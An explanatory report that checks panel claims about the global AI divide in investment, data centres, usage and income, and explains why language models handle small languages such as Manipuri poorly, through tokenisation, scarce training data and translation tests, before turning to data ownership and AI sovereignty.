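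Making a model is different from controlling it. If a hospital in Dhaka downloads an American open-weight model, the model still counts as American, but its developer cannot switch off the hospital's copy. The list also gives a forgotten university program from the 1970s the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Control over the AI that people use may be more concentrated than the list suggests. In mid-2025 ChatGPT, an American product, received nearly 80% of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools, which produce text, images or video.

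For most of the countries that AIFOD serves, the 87% figure understates the gap, because nearly all the other models are Chinese. Besides China, the only developing countries on the World Bank's list were India, with two models, and Argentina, with one.

Nandi also said that 91% of global venture capital goes to high-income countries. The World Bank's 91% covers only AI start-ups, and it is a share of all the money they had raised by July 2025, so it does not show where new money is going. American start-ups had raised over $500 billion, or 73% of the total, while Chinese start-ups had raised 8% and those in all other developing countries together less than 2%. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), a web summary of the same report, also refers simply to "venture capital funding", so the mistake is easy to make.

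The data on start-ups in poorer countries are patchy, as the Bank acknowledges, and the report contains at least one obvious misprint. It lists India as having 4% of about 21,000 start-ups, which would be about 840, but lists the number as 27. Errors of this size would hardly change the shares of money, because the American total is so large.

Nandi also said that high-income countries host 77% of the world's data centres and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Both figures are shares of capacity in June 2025, measured in megawatts, and they cover only co-location centres, which rent out space to customers who bring their own servers. By number of centres, the high-income share was about 72%. The capacity figures don't separate AI from other computing, and they leave out the centres that large technology companies build for themselves, so the AI gap could be wider than 77% implies. High-income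 countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful listed supercomputers, though the list probably undercounts China's machines.

### India's fifth of the world's data

Nandi cited India as a country that is "data rich but infrastructure poor", saying it generates nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only 3% of data-centre capacity. The comparison had circulated in the Indian technology industry since at least May 2024. Das (2024), in *India generates 20% of the world's data*, attributed it to an executive at the chipmaker Intel, who put India's share of data centres at 2%. Four months later, Nasscom's *The Indian Data Center Opportunity* (2024), on the website of India's technology industry association, put India's share of capacity at 3%.

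The Indian government then used the comparison in its Economic Survey for 2025–26. In *Economic Survey 2025-26*, a newspaper article about the survey, Kannan traced the figures to a Nasscom report. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Generates 20% of Global Data*, the survey equated 3% with roughly 150 data centres out of more than 11,000, but 150 out of 11,000 is about 1.4%.

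Estimates of India's share of capacity also vary. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025) put it at about 1% in April 2025, while KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) put it at 2–3% in the financial year 2025–26. Nandi's 3% is at the top of this range, but his general point holds for any value within it.

A country's share of the world's data is much harder to measure. A video filmed in Chennai might sit on an American company's servers in three countries, and a researcher could count it once, three times or not at all. Even if India does produce a fifth of the world's data, that is mainly because it has about 17% of the world's people, and the average Indian produces only slightly more data than the average person elsewhere.

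### The $5 trillion market

The forecast that the AI market will reach nearly $5 trillion "within the decade" comes from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* estimated the market at $189 billion in 2023 and projected $4.8 trillion in 2033. The panel's version is accurate if "within the decade" means within ten years, but too early if it means by 2030.

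The forecast is less reliable than its UN source might suggest. UNCTAD compiled it from various online market research reports. To meet it, sales would have to grow by about 38% a year for ten years, almost twice the rate UNCTAD expected for the 17 new technologies it studied combined. UNCTAD also warned that some sales may have been counted more than once, because the technologies overlap. For instance, a crop-spraying drone that recognises weeds could appear in the totals for drones, robotics and AI.

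Nandi asked how much of this value poorer countries would keep. Market size doesn't show this because it measures sales. Suppose a firm in Dhaka sells an AI service for $100 a month and pays $80 of that to the foreign owner of the model. The market grows by at least $100 a month, but only $20 stays in Bangladesh.

### The founder's $470.9 billion

At the Vienna summit in July 2025, Tianze Zhang said that the United States had "invested $470.9 billion in AI development in 2025", according to MENews247. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute HAI, gives that figure as the total for the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, and $109.1 billion for 2024 alone.

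Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $285.9 billion, so Zhang's figure was about two-thirds too high even for a record year. It also refers to private investment in American companies, and some of that money may have come from abroad. Stanford HAI found that US government spending was far smaller, at about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

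Zhang added that developing countries received less than 1% of global AI funding. That is wrong if China counts as a developing country, because Chinese companies attracted about 6% of private AI investment in 2024. Without China, the figure is close but probably a little low, since India alone received about 0.8% that year.

Private investment is an incomplete measure of AI spending in both the United States and China. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that it leaves out listed companies and firms' internal spending on research and infrastructure. It also leaves out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Counting this money would raise both countries' totals and probably make the rest of the developing world's share even smaller.

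### Connections and skills

People need internet access to use a chatbot. The World Bank reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 27% in low-income ones. Access also varies within countries. Women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025).

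The gap in skills is even wider. The World Bank found that 66% of people in high-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with less than 5% in low-income countries. Someone who has never attached a file to an email will struggle to check a chatbot's answer or notice a forged website. A government can subsidise a phone mast fairly quickly, but teaching these skills to a whole population takes years and requires teachers who already have them.

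Specialists are scarce for a different reason. Many poorer countries train them and then lose them. Low pay helps explain this, since an AI engineer earns about $30,000 a year in Latin America and $150,000 in the United States. In 2024 India lost a net 1.55 AI workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, according to Stanford HAI. Israel, a much richer country, lost them at a higher rate, so low pay is not the only cause.

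Two recent trends may help poorer countries. Job adverts that mention AI have been growing by 16% in upper-middle-income countries and 11% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 2% in high-income countries, though from a lower base. And the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, most steeply in the past year, according to Stanford HAI. Some who would once have moved there may be staying at home, but others may be choosing Luxembourg or the United Arab Emirates, which have been among the biggest gainers.

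### Computing power per head

Nandi's 77% is a share of the world total, which can mislead because the groups of countries differ so much in size. The table uses the World Bank's figures to compare each group's share of co-location capacity with its shares of population and economic output (GDP). In the last two columns, 1 is the world average.

| Countries | People | GDP | Data-centre capacity | Capacity per person | Capacity per dollar of GDP |
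|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17% | 64% | 77% | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| China | 17% | 17% | 7% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All other developing countries | 65% | 19% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Low-income only (also in the row above) | 9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | about 0.01 or less | about 0.3 or less |

High-income countries have 77% of data-centre capacity and 17% of the world's population, which gives them about 4.5 times the average capacity per person. Developing countries other than China have 16% of capacity and 65% of the population, or about a quarter of the average. High-income countries therefore have about 18 times as much capacity per person as those developing countries, and at least 400 times as much as low-income countries.

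Most of the gap between rich countries and developing countries other than China disappears, however, after adjusting for the size of their economies. High-income countries have only about one and a half times as much data centre capacity per dollar of output. This suggests that many developing countries have few data centres largely because they are poor and have few customers for them, so a government that builds far ahead of demand could spend a lot on a data centre that stands empty. Low-income countries are short of capacity even for the size of their economies. Unreliable electricity is one likely reason, since a data centre needs power day and night.

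The number of data centres is a less reliable measure of the divide, because a data centre can be a few rooms or a vast campus. The Pioneer's *India's missing digital infrastructure*, an opinion column, calculates that Switzerland has roughly a hundred times as many data centres per person as India, but the real gap in computing power could be much smaller or larger.

A country without data centres can rent computing power abroad, but the poorest countries seem to rent little. High-income countries bought 84% of American cloud service exports in 2023, while lower-middle-income countries bought 2% and low-income countries almost none. This evidence is thin, because the recorded exports came to $8.3 billion, only about 4% of the revenue of the three largest American cloud companies, and trade statistics omit small amounts between pairs of countries.

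India is likely to narrow the gap. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for projects there and Amazon pledged over $35 billion, though Amazon's sum covers logistics as well as AI. KPMG expects India's share of world capacity to reach about 5% by the financial year 2029–30. Such growth could raise developing countries' combined share even if Chad and Malawi gained nothing.

### Investment is becoming more concentrated

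The United States received about 72% of the world's private AI investment in 2024 and 83% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment in American AI companies grew by 160% in a year, compared with 32% in China and 7% in Europe. By this measure, the gap is growing between the United States and the rest of the world, including Europe.

India was an exception. Its AI companies raised $1.2 billion in 2024 and $4.1 billion in 2025, and its share of the world total rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. A few very large deals can swing these figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, almost ten times as much as all of India's AI companies that year.

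Research is less concentrated. Developing countries produced 46% of scientific publications on AI between 2000 and 2024 but received only 31% of citations. China accounted for 70% of the upper-middle-income group's publications and India for 68% of the lower-middle-income group's, so claims about AI research in "developing countries" are often about these two countries. China also filed 66% of generative AI patents between 2014 and 2023, while no low-income country filed an AI patent in the past decade.

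### Who uses AI

Generative AI has spread quickly in middle-income countries. According to the World Bank, they accounted for over 40% of visits to ChatGPT in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam among the leading users. That share was large compared with their share of the world economy. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits.

Populous countries tend to have more total visits, so the proportion of people who use a tool is a better guide. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The upper-middle-income figure probably understates overall AI use, because ChatGPT was not officially available in China, where people use domestic chatbots instead.

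These percentages also leave out people offline. Multiplying each by the share of people online suggests that about 22% of people in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.2% in low-income countries. This widens the gap from about 34-fold among internet users to nearly 120-fold among the whole population.

Counts that include AI tools other than ChatGPT show a smaller gap. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that 1.2 billion people use AI, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Those countries have about five-sixths of the world's people, so a person in a rich country is roughly twice as likely to use AI as a person in a developing one. UNDP estimates that about two-thirds of people use AI in some rich countries, and close to 5% in many low-income ones. The 5% figure is much higher than the World Bank's for ChatGPT in low-income countries, probably because it covers more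 tools and because good surveys are scarce there.

About 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption reaches record levels in 2025*. Stanford HAI's much higher figure, that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, cannot refer to the whole world. Stanford HAI also reported that AI use rises with national income, with some exceptions. The United States ranked 24th, at 28.3%, while Singapore reached 61%. A country can therefore use AI widely without leading its development. This is encouraging for countries that will never train a leading model.

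The gap in use may be widening again. Middle-income countries provided more than half of ChatGPT's traffic six months after its launch, but their share had fallen to a little over 40% by April 2025. Digital Watch reported that later in 2025, use grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North (the richer countries) as in the Global South. Such comparisons depend on how growth is measured. If use rises from 20% to 22% of people in one country and from 10% to 11% in another, the first has gained twice as many percentage points, but use has grown by a tenth in both.

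Among companies, the link with national income is weaker. On average, 8% of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2023. The World Bank's figures for Brazil, Colombia and Türkiye are 13%, 7% and 6%. In an IBM survey of large companies, nearly 60% of those in India were using AI, but that doesn't show how common AI is in the small workshops and family shops where many Indians work.

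### Does AI widen income gaps between countries?

Nandi reportedly told the panel that the UN and the World Bank had described the current path as an "era of divergence". The phrase comes from UNDP, which warned in December 2025 that AI "risks" starting such an era unless governments act. The World Bank wrote only that the income gap between rich and poor economies "may widen further". Both were warning about what could happen, so either Nandi or the reporter misstated their position.

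UNDP's language has varied. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told journalists that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Arise News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between developed and developing countries*. But Schellekens (2025) opened *The Next Great Divergence*, slides on the same report, with a warning about technology forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison had expected films to replace books.

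The argument for divergence starts from the industrial revolution. UNDP notes that in 1800 most countries were poor and there was almost no income gap between regions. By 1900 the countries that had industrialised were far richer and their people lived much longer. Over the past half-century many poorer countries have been catching up, partly by adopting technology from elsewhere. UNDP fears that AI could reverse this, because countries that already have good connectivity, skilled workers and capable governments will gain from it first.

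Poor countries might also gain less from AI even if everyone could use the same tools, because AI mostly helps office workers and rich countries have more of them. UNCTAD adds that automation could reduce the advantage of cheap labour, which is how many countries attracted their first factories. The World Bank raises the possibility of "premature de-professionalization", in which a country's share of skilled office jobs stops growing while the country is still fairly poor. For example, a country that hoped to move from making clothes into accounting might find that software already does much of that work.

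Those who expect the gap to narrow point to experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. The World Bank cites several such studies of office work, and Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development. If AI gives a new call-centre worker in Manila some of the skill of an experienced one in Chicago, companies have more reason to send work to Manila. Better translation could also help small exporters, and a rural nurse could get advice that once required a specialist in the capital. UNDP itself estimates that AI could raise annual economic growth in Asia and the Pacific by around two percentage points.

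These experiments compare workers who have the same tool and often the same employer, so they are weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone uses AI. They also study AI that assists workers, whereas a company that can automate the whole call needs no call-center workers in Manila or Chicago. Stanford HAI found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level. Something other than AI may explain part of that drop, but junior programming is work that countries such as India sell abroad.

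Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American GDP by only about 1% over ten years. UNDP's figure of two percentage points a year would add about 22% over the same period, though for a different region. Acemoglu assumed that companies could profitably automate fewer than 5% of tasks within a decade. His estimate is probably too low, because models have become far more capable since then. The World Bank relied on his estimate and expected a modest effect in the short term, with an even smaller one in poorer countries. If so, the income gap between rich and poor countries would widen slightly even if AI made no country poorer.

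UNDP's estimate for Asia and the Pacific doesn't settle the question either, because the region includes Singapore and China as well as Nepal and Papua New Guinea. Faster regional growth could bring the region closer to the United States while its poorest countries fell further behind their neighbours.

The case for divergence is stronger for low-income countries, because most people there are still offline and AI cannot raise the output of people who don't use it. Middle-income countries already use AI widely enough to benefit, and their outcome depends more on whether foreign customers use it to assist the workers they hire abroad or to replace them. The World Bank still treated the matter as open at its own AI summit in Seoul in October 2026. In the announcement, *Global AI & Digital Summit* (2026), it asked whether AI would "widen opportunity or deepen inequality" in developing countries.

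## Why do language models serve small languages badly?

Haobam Joyremba argued in Bangkok that regions without structured digital data are "virtually invisible" to mainstream language models, India Today NE reported. According to Northeast Today, he said these regions include parts of India's North East, which contains his state, Manipur. Recent tests suggest that he was nearly right about the smallest languages but overstated the problem for Manipuri, the state's main language.

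Manipuri, also called Meitei, has about 1.8 million speakers and is one of India's 22 official languages. People write it in Bengali script, which Bengali and Assamese also use, or in Meetei Mayek, an older script of its own. It is a low-resource language, meaning there is little digital text or speech to train models on.

Joyremba's claim covers two problems. A model may write poor Manipuri because its training data contained little of the language. Or it may write the language well but lack the opening hours of a clinic in a hill district because nobody has put them online. A table of clinic hours would solve the second problem but hardly help with the first, which requires a lot of ordinary Manipuri prose.

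### How a language gets lost in training

Developers collect most of their training text with web crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Other software sorts the pages by language and removes duplicates and junk. The model then trains on what is left. This process misses newspapers that exist only on paper and scanned pages that nobody has converted into text.

The amount of text available online varies enormously between languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists each language's estimated share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English has 41%, Nepali 0.05% and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, 0.0001%. In a collection of ten trillion words with the same proportions, English would have about four trillion words and Dzongkha ten million, or about a hundred long books. The number of speakers explains only part of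 the difference. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but a small share, because much of the Philippine internet is in English.

Text in a language with two scripts can be even harder to find. When Google's researchers gathered web text for *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), nearly all the Manipuri they found was in Bengali script. They found so little in Meetei Mayek, the language's other script, that they first thought it was archaic. The Indian government has been reviving it, though few people can read it yet.

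Developers can give a small language more weight by repeating its text during training. But a model learns less from each repetition and may start to memorise the text.

Models don't learn each language from scratch, however. A model that has learned arithmetic from English text can often do arithmetic in Nepali. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same material and questions in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. The answers were worse in those 16 than in English, but about four-fifths of the average loss also occurred in Portuguese, which has plenty of text online. Most of the loss therefore came from switching from English to another language, rather than from using a smaller language than Portuguese.

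Vocabulary and grammar carry over between languages less reliably than reasoning, and a model asked for a small language can slip into a larger neighbouring one. In *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages*, Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate into Bodo, which shares a script with Hindi but belongs to a different language family. Gemini sometimes produced text close to Hindi until the researchers told it explicitly that Bodo was a different language. When they asked for the Meetei Mayek script, it occasionally switched to Bengali script.

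### Why a Manipuri sentence costs more

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens using a fixed list that the developer drew up before training. The usual way to build the list is to start with the smallest units of stored text and repeatedly join the pair that occurs together most often in a sample. If most of the sample is English, "the" gets its own token early on, while a common Manipuri word may never get one and has to be split into several.

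The smallest units are bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in either Bengali script or Meetei Mayek. In English, the name "Manipur" has seven letters and takes seven bytes. In either Manipuri script, it has six characters (four consonants and two vowel signs) and takes 18 bytes. A tokeniser with no multi-byte pieces for the script splits the name into single bytes and uses 18 tokens for it.

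Vowel signs have caused further problems because some older tokenisers did not count them as letters. These tokenisers split words at every vowel sign, so the pieces on either side could never be merged into one token. Later designs largely avoid this. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2 used about 11 tokens per Nepali word, GPT-4's used 7 and GPT-4o's used 2.3. English words took between 1.2 and 1.3 tokens with all three.

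Manipuri has also gained from OpenAI's newer tokeniser. *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (Tamang, 2024) tested 12 tokenisers on a short Manipuri phrase, apparently in Bengali script. The published ratios imply that the phrase had 17 characters and 49 bytes. GPT-4's tokeniser split it into 22 tokens and GPT-4o's into 11, while the worst of the 12 produced 49, one per byte.

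*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current models still use GPT-4o's tokeniser. With that tokeniser, an English sentence of 20 words, or about 120 characters, takes about 25 tokens. If the Manipuri translation has the same number of characters and splits at the same rate as Tamang's phrase, which takes 11 tokens for 17 characters, it takes about 78 tokens. At one token per byte, it would take about 346, since the phrase has 49 bytes for its 17 characters.

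*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) describes the effects of needing more tokens for the same text. The cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, because companies charge per token. The time a model needs to write a reply rises in the same proportion. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, holds proportionately less. The table uses Somide's prices for GPT-5, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a window of 128,000 tokens. It also assumes that each reply is as long as the sentence and that the model writes 100 tokens a second.

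| One 20-word sentence | Tokens | Cost of a million sentences with replies | Time to write one reply | Sentences that fit in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | $310 | 0.25 seconds | 5,120 |
| Manipuri in Bengali script (estimate) | 78 | $980 | 0.8 seconds | 1,640 |
| Either script at one token per byte | 346 | $4,300 | 3.5 seconds | 370 |

The middle row is a rough estimate because it is based on a single phrase. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) used far more text and found a smaller gap. An OpenAI tokeniser with the same text vocabulary used 2.41 tokens per Manipuri word and 1.33 per English word, a ratio of 1.8. But the Manipuri and English texts were not translations of each other, so they may have differed in content. The paper also labels the Manipuri text as Meetei Mayek, although each token covered more than five bytes on average, which suggests the text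 was in Bengali script. A fair estimate is that Manipuri in Bengali script takes two to three times as many tokens as English.

Another Indian language is already at the level shown in the bottom row. Santali, which also has its own script, needs 13.7 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser, according to Arimbur and colleagues, while Hindi needs only 1.57 times as many. Text in Meetei Mayek could fare as badly as Santali.

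A buyer can sometimes avoid most of the extra cost by choosing a different model. Somide estimated that a service handling a million long queries a month would cost about $183,000 a year on GPT-5 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, an Ethiopian language that needs 7.4 times as many tokens. On Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, the Amharic service would cost $49,500, because Gemma uses far fewer tokens for Amharic and each token costs less. That is cheaper than English on GPT-5, but the saving is only useful if Gemma's Amharic is good enough. Switching tokenisers did not help with N'Ko, a West African script, which took about nine times as many tokens as English on all four tokenisers that Somide compared for cost.

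### What the tests found

Dhawan and colleagues tested machine translation of Manipuri in both its scripts, Bengali and Meetei Mayek. For each new sentence, their system searched a bank of human translations for similar sentences and included up to 80 of them, with some further examples, in a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each result by how closely its letters and words matched a human translation, with 100 being a perfect match. Translations from English scored 62 in Bengali script and 37 in Meetei Mayek. Translations into English scored 68 from Bengali script and 53 from Meetei Mayek.

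These figures come from a trial run that took its sentences from the same collection as the examples, which probably made the task easier. In the final test, Bengali script still gave better results when Gemini translated into English, but Meetei Mayek did better in the other direction. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that Gemini was trained on much more Manipuri in Bengali script, but they acknowledge that this can't explain the reversal. The script clearly matters, but it is hard to say by how much.

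M-GATE gives a better idea of the gap between large and small languages, because it tested 53 models on 30 languages with the same English sentences. Each model translated a sentence into another language and back, and three AI judges compared the result with the original. Scores correlated strongly with a language's share of Common Crawl (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). Low-resource languages scored far lower than the rest, but the gap has been narrowing as new models have been released.

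Round-trip translation can hide mistakes. If a model uses the wrong Dzongkha word for "fever" and then translates it back as "fever", the judges won't notice the error, but a patient in Bhutan would. M-GATE also excludes languages with unresolved disputes over spelling or script, which probably rules out Manipuri.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 75 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on low-resource languages scored 44.

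Burmese, a relative of Manipuri with many more speakers, has gained on Spanish in machine translation but not on Hindi. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) scores translations of health and emergency material using BLEU, which counts the word sequences they share with a human translation. From Burmese into English, GPT-4o scored 27.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 33.9. Spanish hardly changed, so its lead over Burmese shrank from 26 points to 19, but Hindi improved as much as Burmese and stayed 19 points ahead. Google's ordinary translation service scored 36.7 on Burmese, higher than any of the chatbots.

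Translation is also one of the tasks language models do best. *IndicParam* (2025) tested 20 models on over 13,000 questions in 11 Indian languages with little text online (Manipuri was not one of them), and no model averaged above 58%. M-GATE's grammar test, in which models had to spot incorrect sentences, was harder still. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although linguists had chosen the sentences to be difficult for models.

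A model's skill at one task does not reliably predict its skill at another. GPT-5.5 was the best translator in M-GATE but did worse than guessing on Fijian grammar, according to tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that developers' claims to support over 100 languages were least informative for the hardest low-resource languages. A health ministry choosing a chatbot would learn more from testing it on a few hundred questions from the ministry's own patients, with local nurses marking the answers, than from any of these rankings.

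Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further since these tests. "Virtually invisible" no longer describes Manipuri in Bengali script. The phrase better fits languages such as Tagin, from Arunachal Pradesh, another north-eastern state. Dhawan and colleagues' system scored 24 and 18 on Tagin in the final test.

### More text, real or translated

The most direct remedy is to collect more text, and a useful amount can be small. Dhawan and colleagues' bank for Manipuri in Bengali script held about 22,500 sentence pairs. One translator translating 200 sentences a day could produce that many in about five months, and nobody would have to retrain the model.

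The subject matter of the sentences matters as much as their number. The team also prepared about 29,000 machine-translated image captions in Manipuri, but left them out because the test consisted of sports news and government proceedings. A clinic that wants a translation tool should therefore collect sentences from clinics. The Human Colossus Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, argued similarly at AIFOD's Geneva summit in January 2025 that less digitised countries could gain an advantage through accurate, traceable data rather than quantity. This argument is more convincing for adapting an existing model than for training a new one, which still takes vast amounts of text.

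Putting examples in the prompt also works least well for the languages where it is most needed. The more tokens a language takes for the same text, the fewer examples fit in the context window, as *IndicGenBench* (2024) found for Indian languages such as Odia and Punjabi. Larger windows have eased this problem, but users still pay for every token.

Machines can produce training text much faster than people. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) machine-translates English documents into Manipuri in Bengali script, then converts them into Meetei Mayek with a fixed table of characters, because generating long texts directly in Meetei Mayek was less stable. Another AI model checks the results against the English, but native readers have not yet checked them. If the translation system always gets a certain verb ending wrong, a model trained on its output will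 learn the mistake as correct Manipuri. The model may also learn some Manipuri from a translated guide to American tax returns without learning anything about Manipur.

Converting Bengali script into Meetei Mayek is also easier than the reverse. Several Bengali characters can correspond to a single Meetei Mayek one, as Google's researchers explained, so software can convert into Meetei Mayek without guessing. An app that converts questions typed in Meetei Mayek into Bengali script would have to work out which Bengali character to use.

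### Better tokenisers and further training

New tokenisers have brought the largest measured reductions in token counts. One design by Arimbur and colleagues has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's tokeniser but uses 53% fewer tokens for Manipuri in Bengali script and 6% fewer for English. It would cut the sentence in the table from 78 tokens to about 37. The tokeniser of ManipuriGPT, a project devoted to the language, averages 3.65 characters per token across its scripts. At that rate, the sentence would take about 33 tokens.

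One tokeniser can serve only a limited number of languages well, because each token on its list takes a place that another language could have used. Arimbur and colleagues increased the sample text for the 44 languages on which an earlier version of their tokeniser had trailed GPT-4o. The new version overtook GPT-4o on 33 languages but fell behind on eight others, including Greek and Korean, and lost some of its advantage on Indian languages.

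Fewer tokens make a model cheaper and faster, but not necessarily better. Rana and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their tokenisers. The model with the new tokeniser had 44% higher throughput when generating text, but the two scored almost the same on tests in English and Indian languages. *Beyond Multilinguality* (Nyalang, 2026) compared a model built for Manipuri with MuRIL, an older model for Indian languages. MuRIL used fewer tokens per word, 3.29 against 4.65, but barely distinguished sentences with similar meanings from unrelated ones, while the Manipuri model separated them clearly.

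Using more tokens may sometimes help. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) describes a tokeniser that never splits a written syllable in a way the script doesn't allow. It used about 10% more tokens on Telugu, a south Indian language, but perplexity fell from 166 to 85. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Part of the drop is automatic, because shorter pieces are easier to guess. Adjusting for the extra tokens leaves an improvement of about a fifth.

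Developers can also improve an existing model instead of starting again. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) trained a new tokeniser on Assamese, whose script is nearly the same as the Bengali script in which Manipuri can be written. It then added the new tokens to the vocabulary of a small Gemma 4 model and enlarged the model to fit them. This method requires further training on text in the language, because the model has not yet learned what the new tokens mean. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a similar extension cut tokens per word by an average of 39% across eight Indian languages, all much larger than Manipuri.

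Further training can improve quality as well as speed. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Burmese and found that training on South-East Asian languages brought substantial gains and mattered more than model size. A Tibetan research centre in India says that, in its internal tests, its model Monlam Melong correctly answered 73% of about 1,500 questions on Tibetan history, literature and grammar, ahead of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek (Chokyi, 2025, *At 2025 Monlam Manifest, Centre Declares Melong Outperforms Global AI in Tibetan*). A local team may well beat a global company on questions about its own literature, but an outside test would be more convincing.

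India's government runs a public platform, Bhashini, with over 350 language models across the country's 22 official languages, according to CeRAI's *AI Governance In South Asia*. That number doesn't measure how well any of the models handles a smaller language such as Manipuri.

### Starting with speech

Many people speak a language that they can't read or write comfortably. A speech-first system lets them ask a question aloud and hear the answer, without having to choose a script. The system may have to turn their speech into text, translate the question into English, find an answer, translate it back and read it out. If each of these five steps preserves the meaning 95% of the time, only about 77% of answers come through intact. Some newer systems work on speech directly and skip several steps, but they need many hours of recordings in the language, which someone has to go out and make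 if the language is small.

### Who should own the data?

Joyremba wanted regions like his to become visible to language models, but he also warned of "unchecked data extraction". These concerns conflict because putting more of a community's text online can help models learn its language, but also makes it easier for companies to take the text without asking.

*India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, warns that this way of gathering data risks "stealing" intellectual property from Indigenous peoples and grassroots groups. For example, if a village records its elders describing which plants treat a fever, a company could train a model on the recordings and sell the village a health app without paying the elders. The elders may also have considered some of that knowledge private, in which case paying them would not make up for its disclosure.

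At a United Nations session on Indigenous peoples and AI, a speaker for the Sami Parliament in Norway called for "free, prior, and informed consent", which means that a community can refuse before anyone collects its data. The speaker also wanted the Sami included in Norway's national AI programme so that new language models would benefit their communities.

A community can also publish its data under a licence with conditions. The licence might let local schools and researchers use the recordings for free but require companies to pay or share the finished model. Local ownership goes further, because the community keeps the data and trains a model itself, as the Tibetan centre has done.

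But licences are hard to enforce. People can rarely tell which recordings were used to train a finished model, and a village can't easily sue a company on another continent. It may also be unclear who can give consent for a language whose speakers live in several countries. Refusing access also has drawbacks, mainly for speakers. If companies can't use any Manipuri text, a student in Imphal who relies on a free chatbot will keep getting poor answers.

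Much of the most useful text, such as school textbooks, public health leaflets and government notices, raises none of these problems because it is meant for everyone. Manipur's government could publish its own texts of this kind as plain text in both scripts instead of as scanned pages. Communities could then reserve stricter conditions for stories, songs and medical knowledge.

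## What is AI sovereignty, and how much of it can a country have?

AI sovereignty is a matter of degree. A small country can control its official data, its laws and its choice of suppliers, but it can't make its own advanced chips and is very unlikely to train a leading AI model. Much of the disagreement over the term is about whether it means owning AI or being able to inspect, choose and replace it.

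### Competing definitions

Dip Nandi, who moderated the main panel in Bangkok, divided AI sovereignty into data, economic and cultural sovereignty. The American Bazaar did not report his definitions, but presumably a country has data sovereignty if it decides who may use its records, economic sovereignty if it keeps a fair share of the money from AI, and cultural sovereignty if AI speaks its languages and fits its customs. Nandi said the aim was AI that solves local problems, such as poor maternal health in sub-Saharan Africa, and that sovereignty did not require isolation.

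A country can achieve one of these aims and miss another. If Bangladesh licensed hospital scans to a foreign company on strict terms, it would keep control of the data, but most of the profit might still go abroad.

The next day, Mikael Loefstrand argued that data sovereignty depends on control of the data rather than its location, and that control has three properties. Visibility means that a country can audit who reads and processes its data. Enforceability means that technical barriers, not just promises, prevent misuse and copying. Reversibility means that the country can move or delete the data, or leave the supplier, without disrupting public services. An official could use these properties as tests for a contract, which would be hard to do with Nandi's aims. But the tests cover only data, so a country could pass all of them without having any AI that works in its own language.

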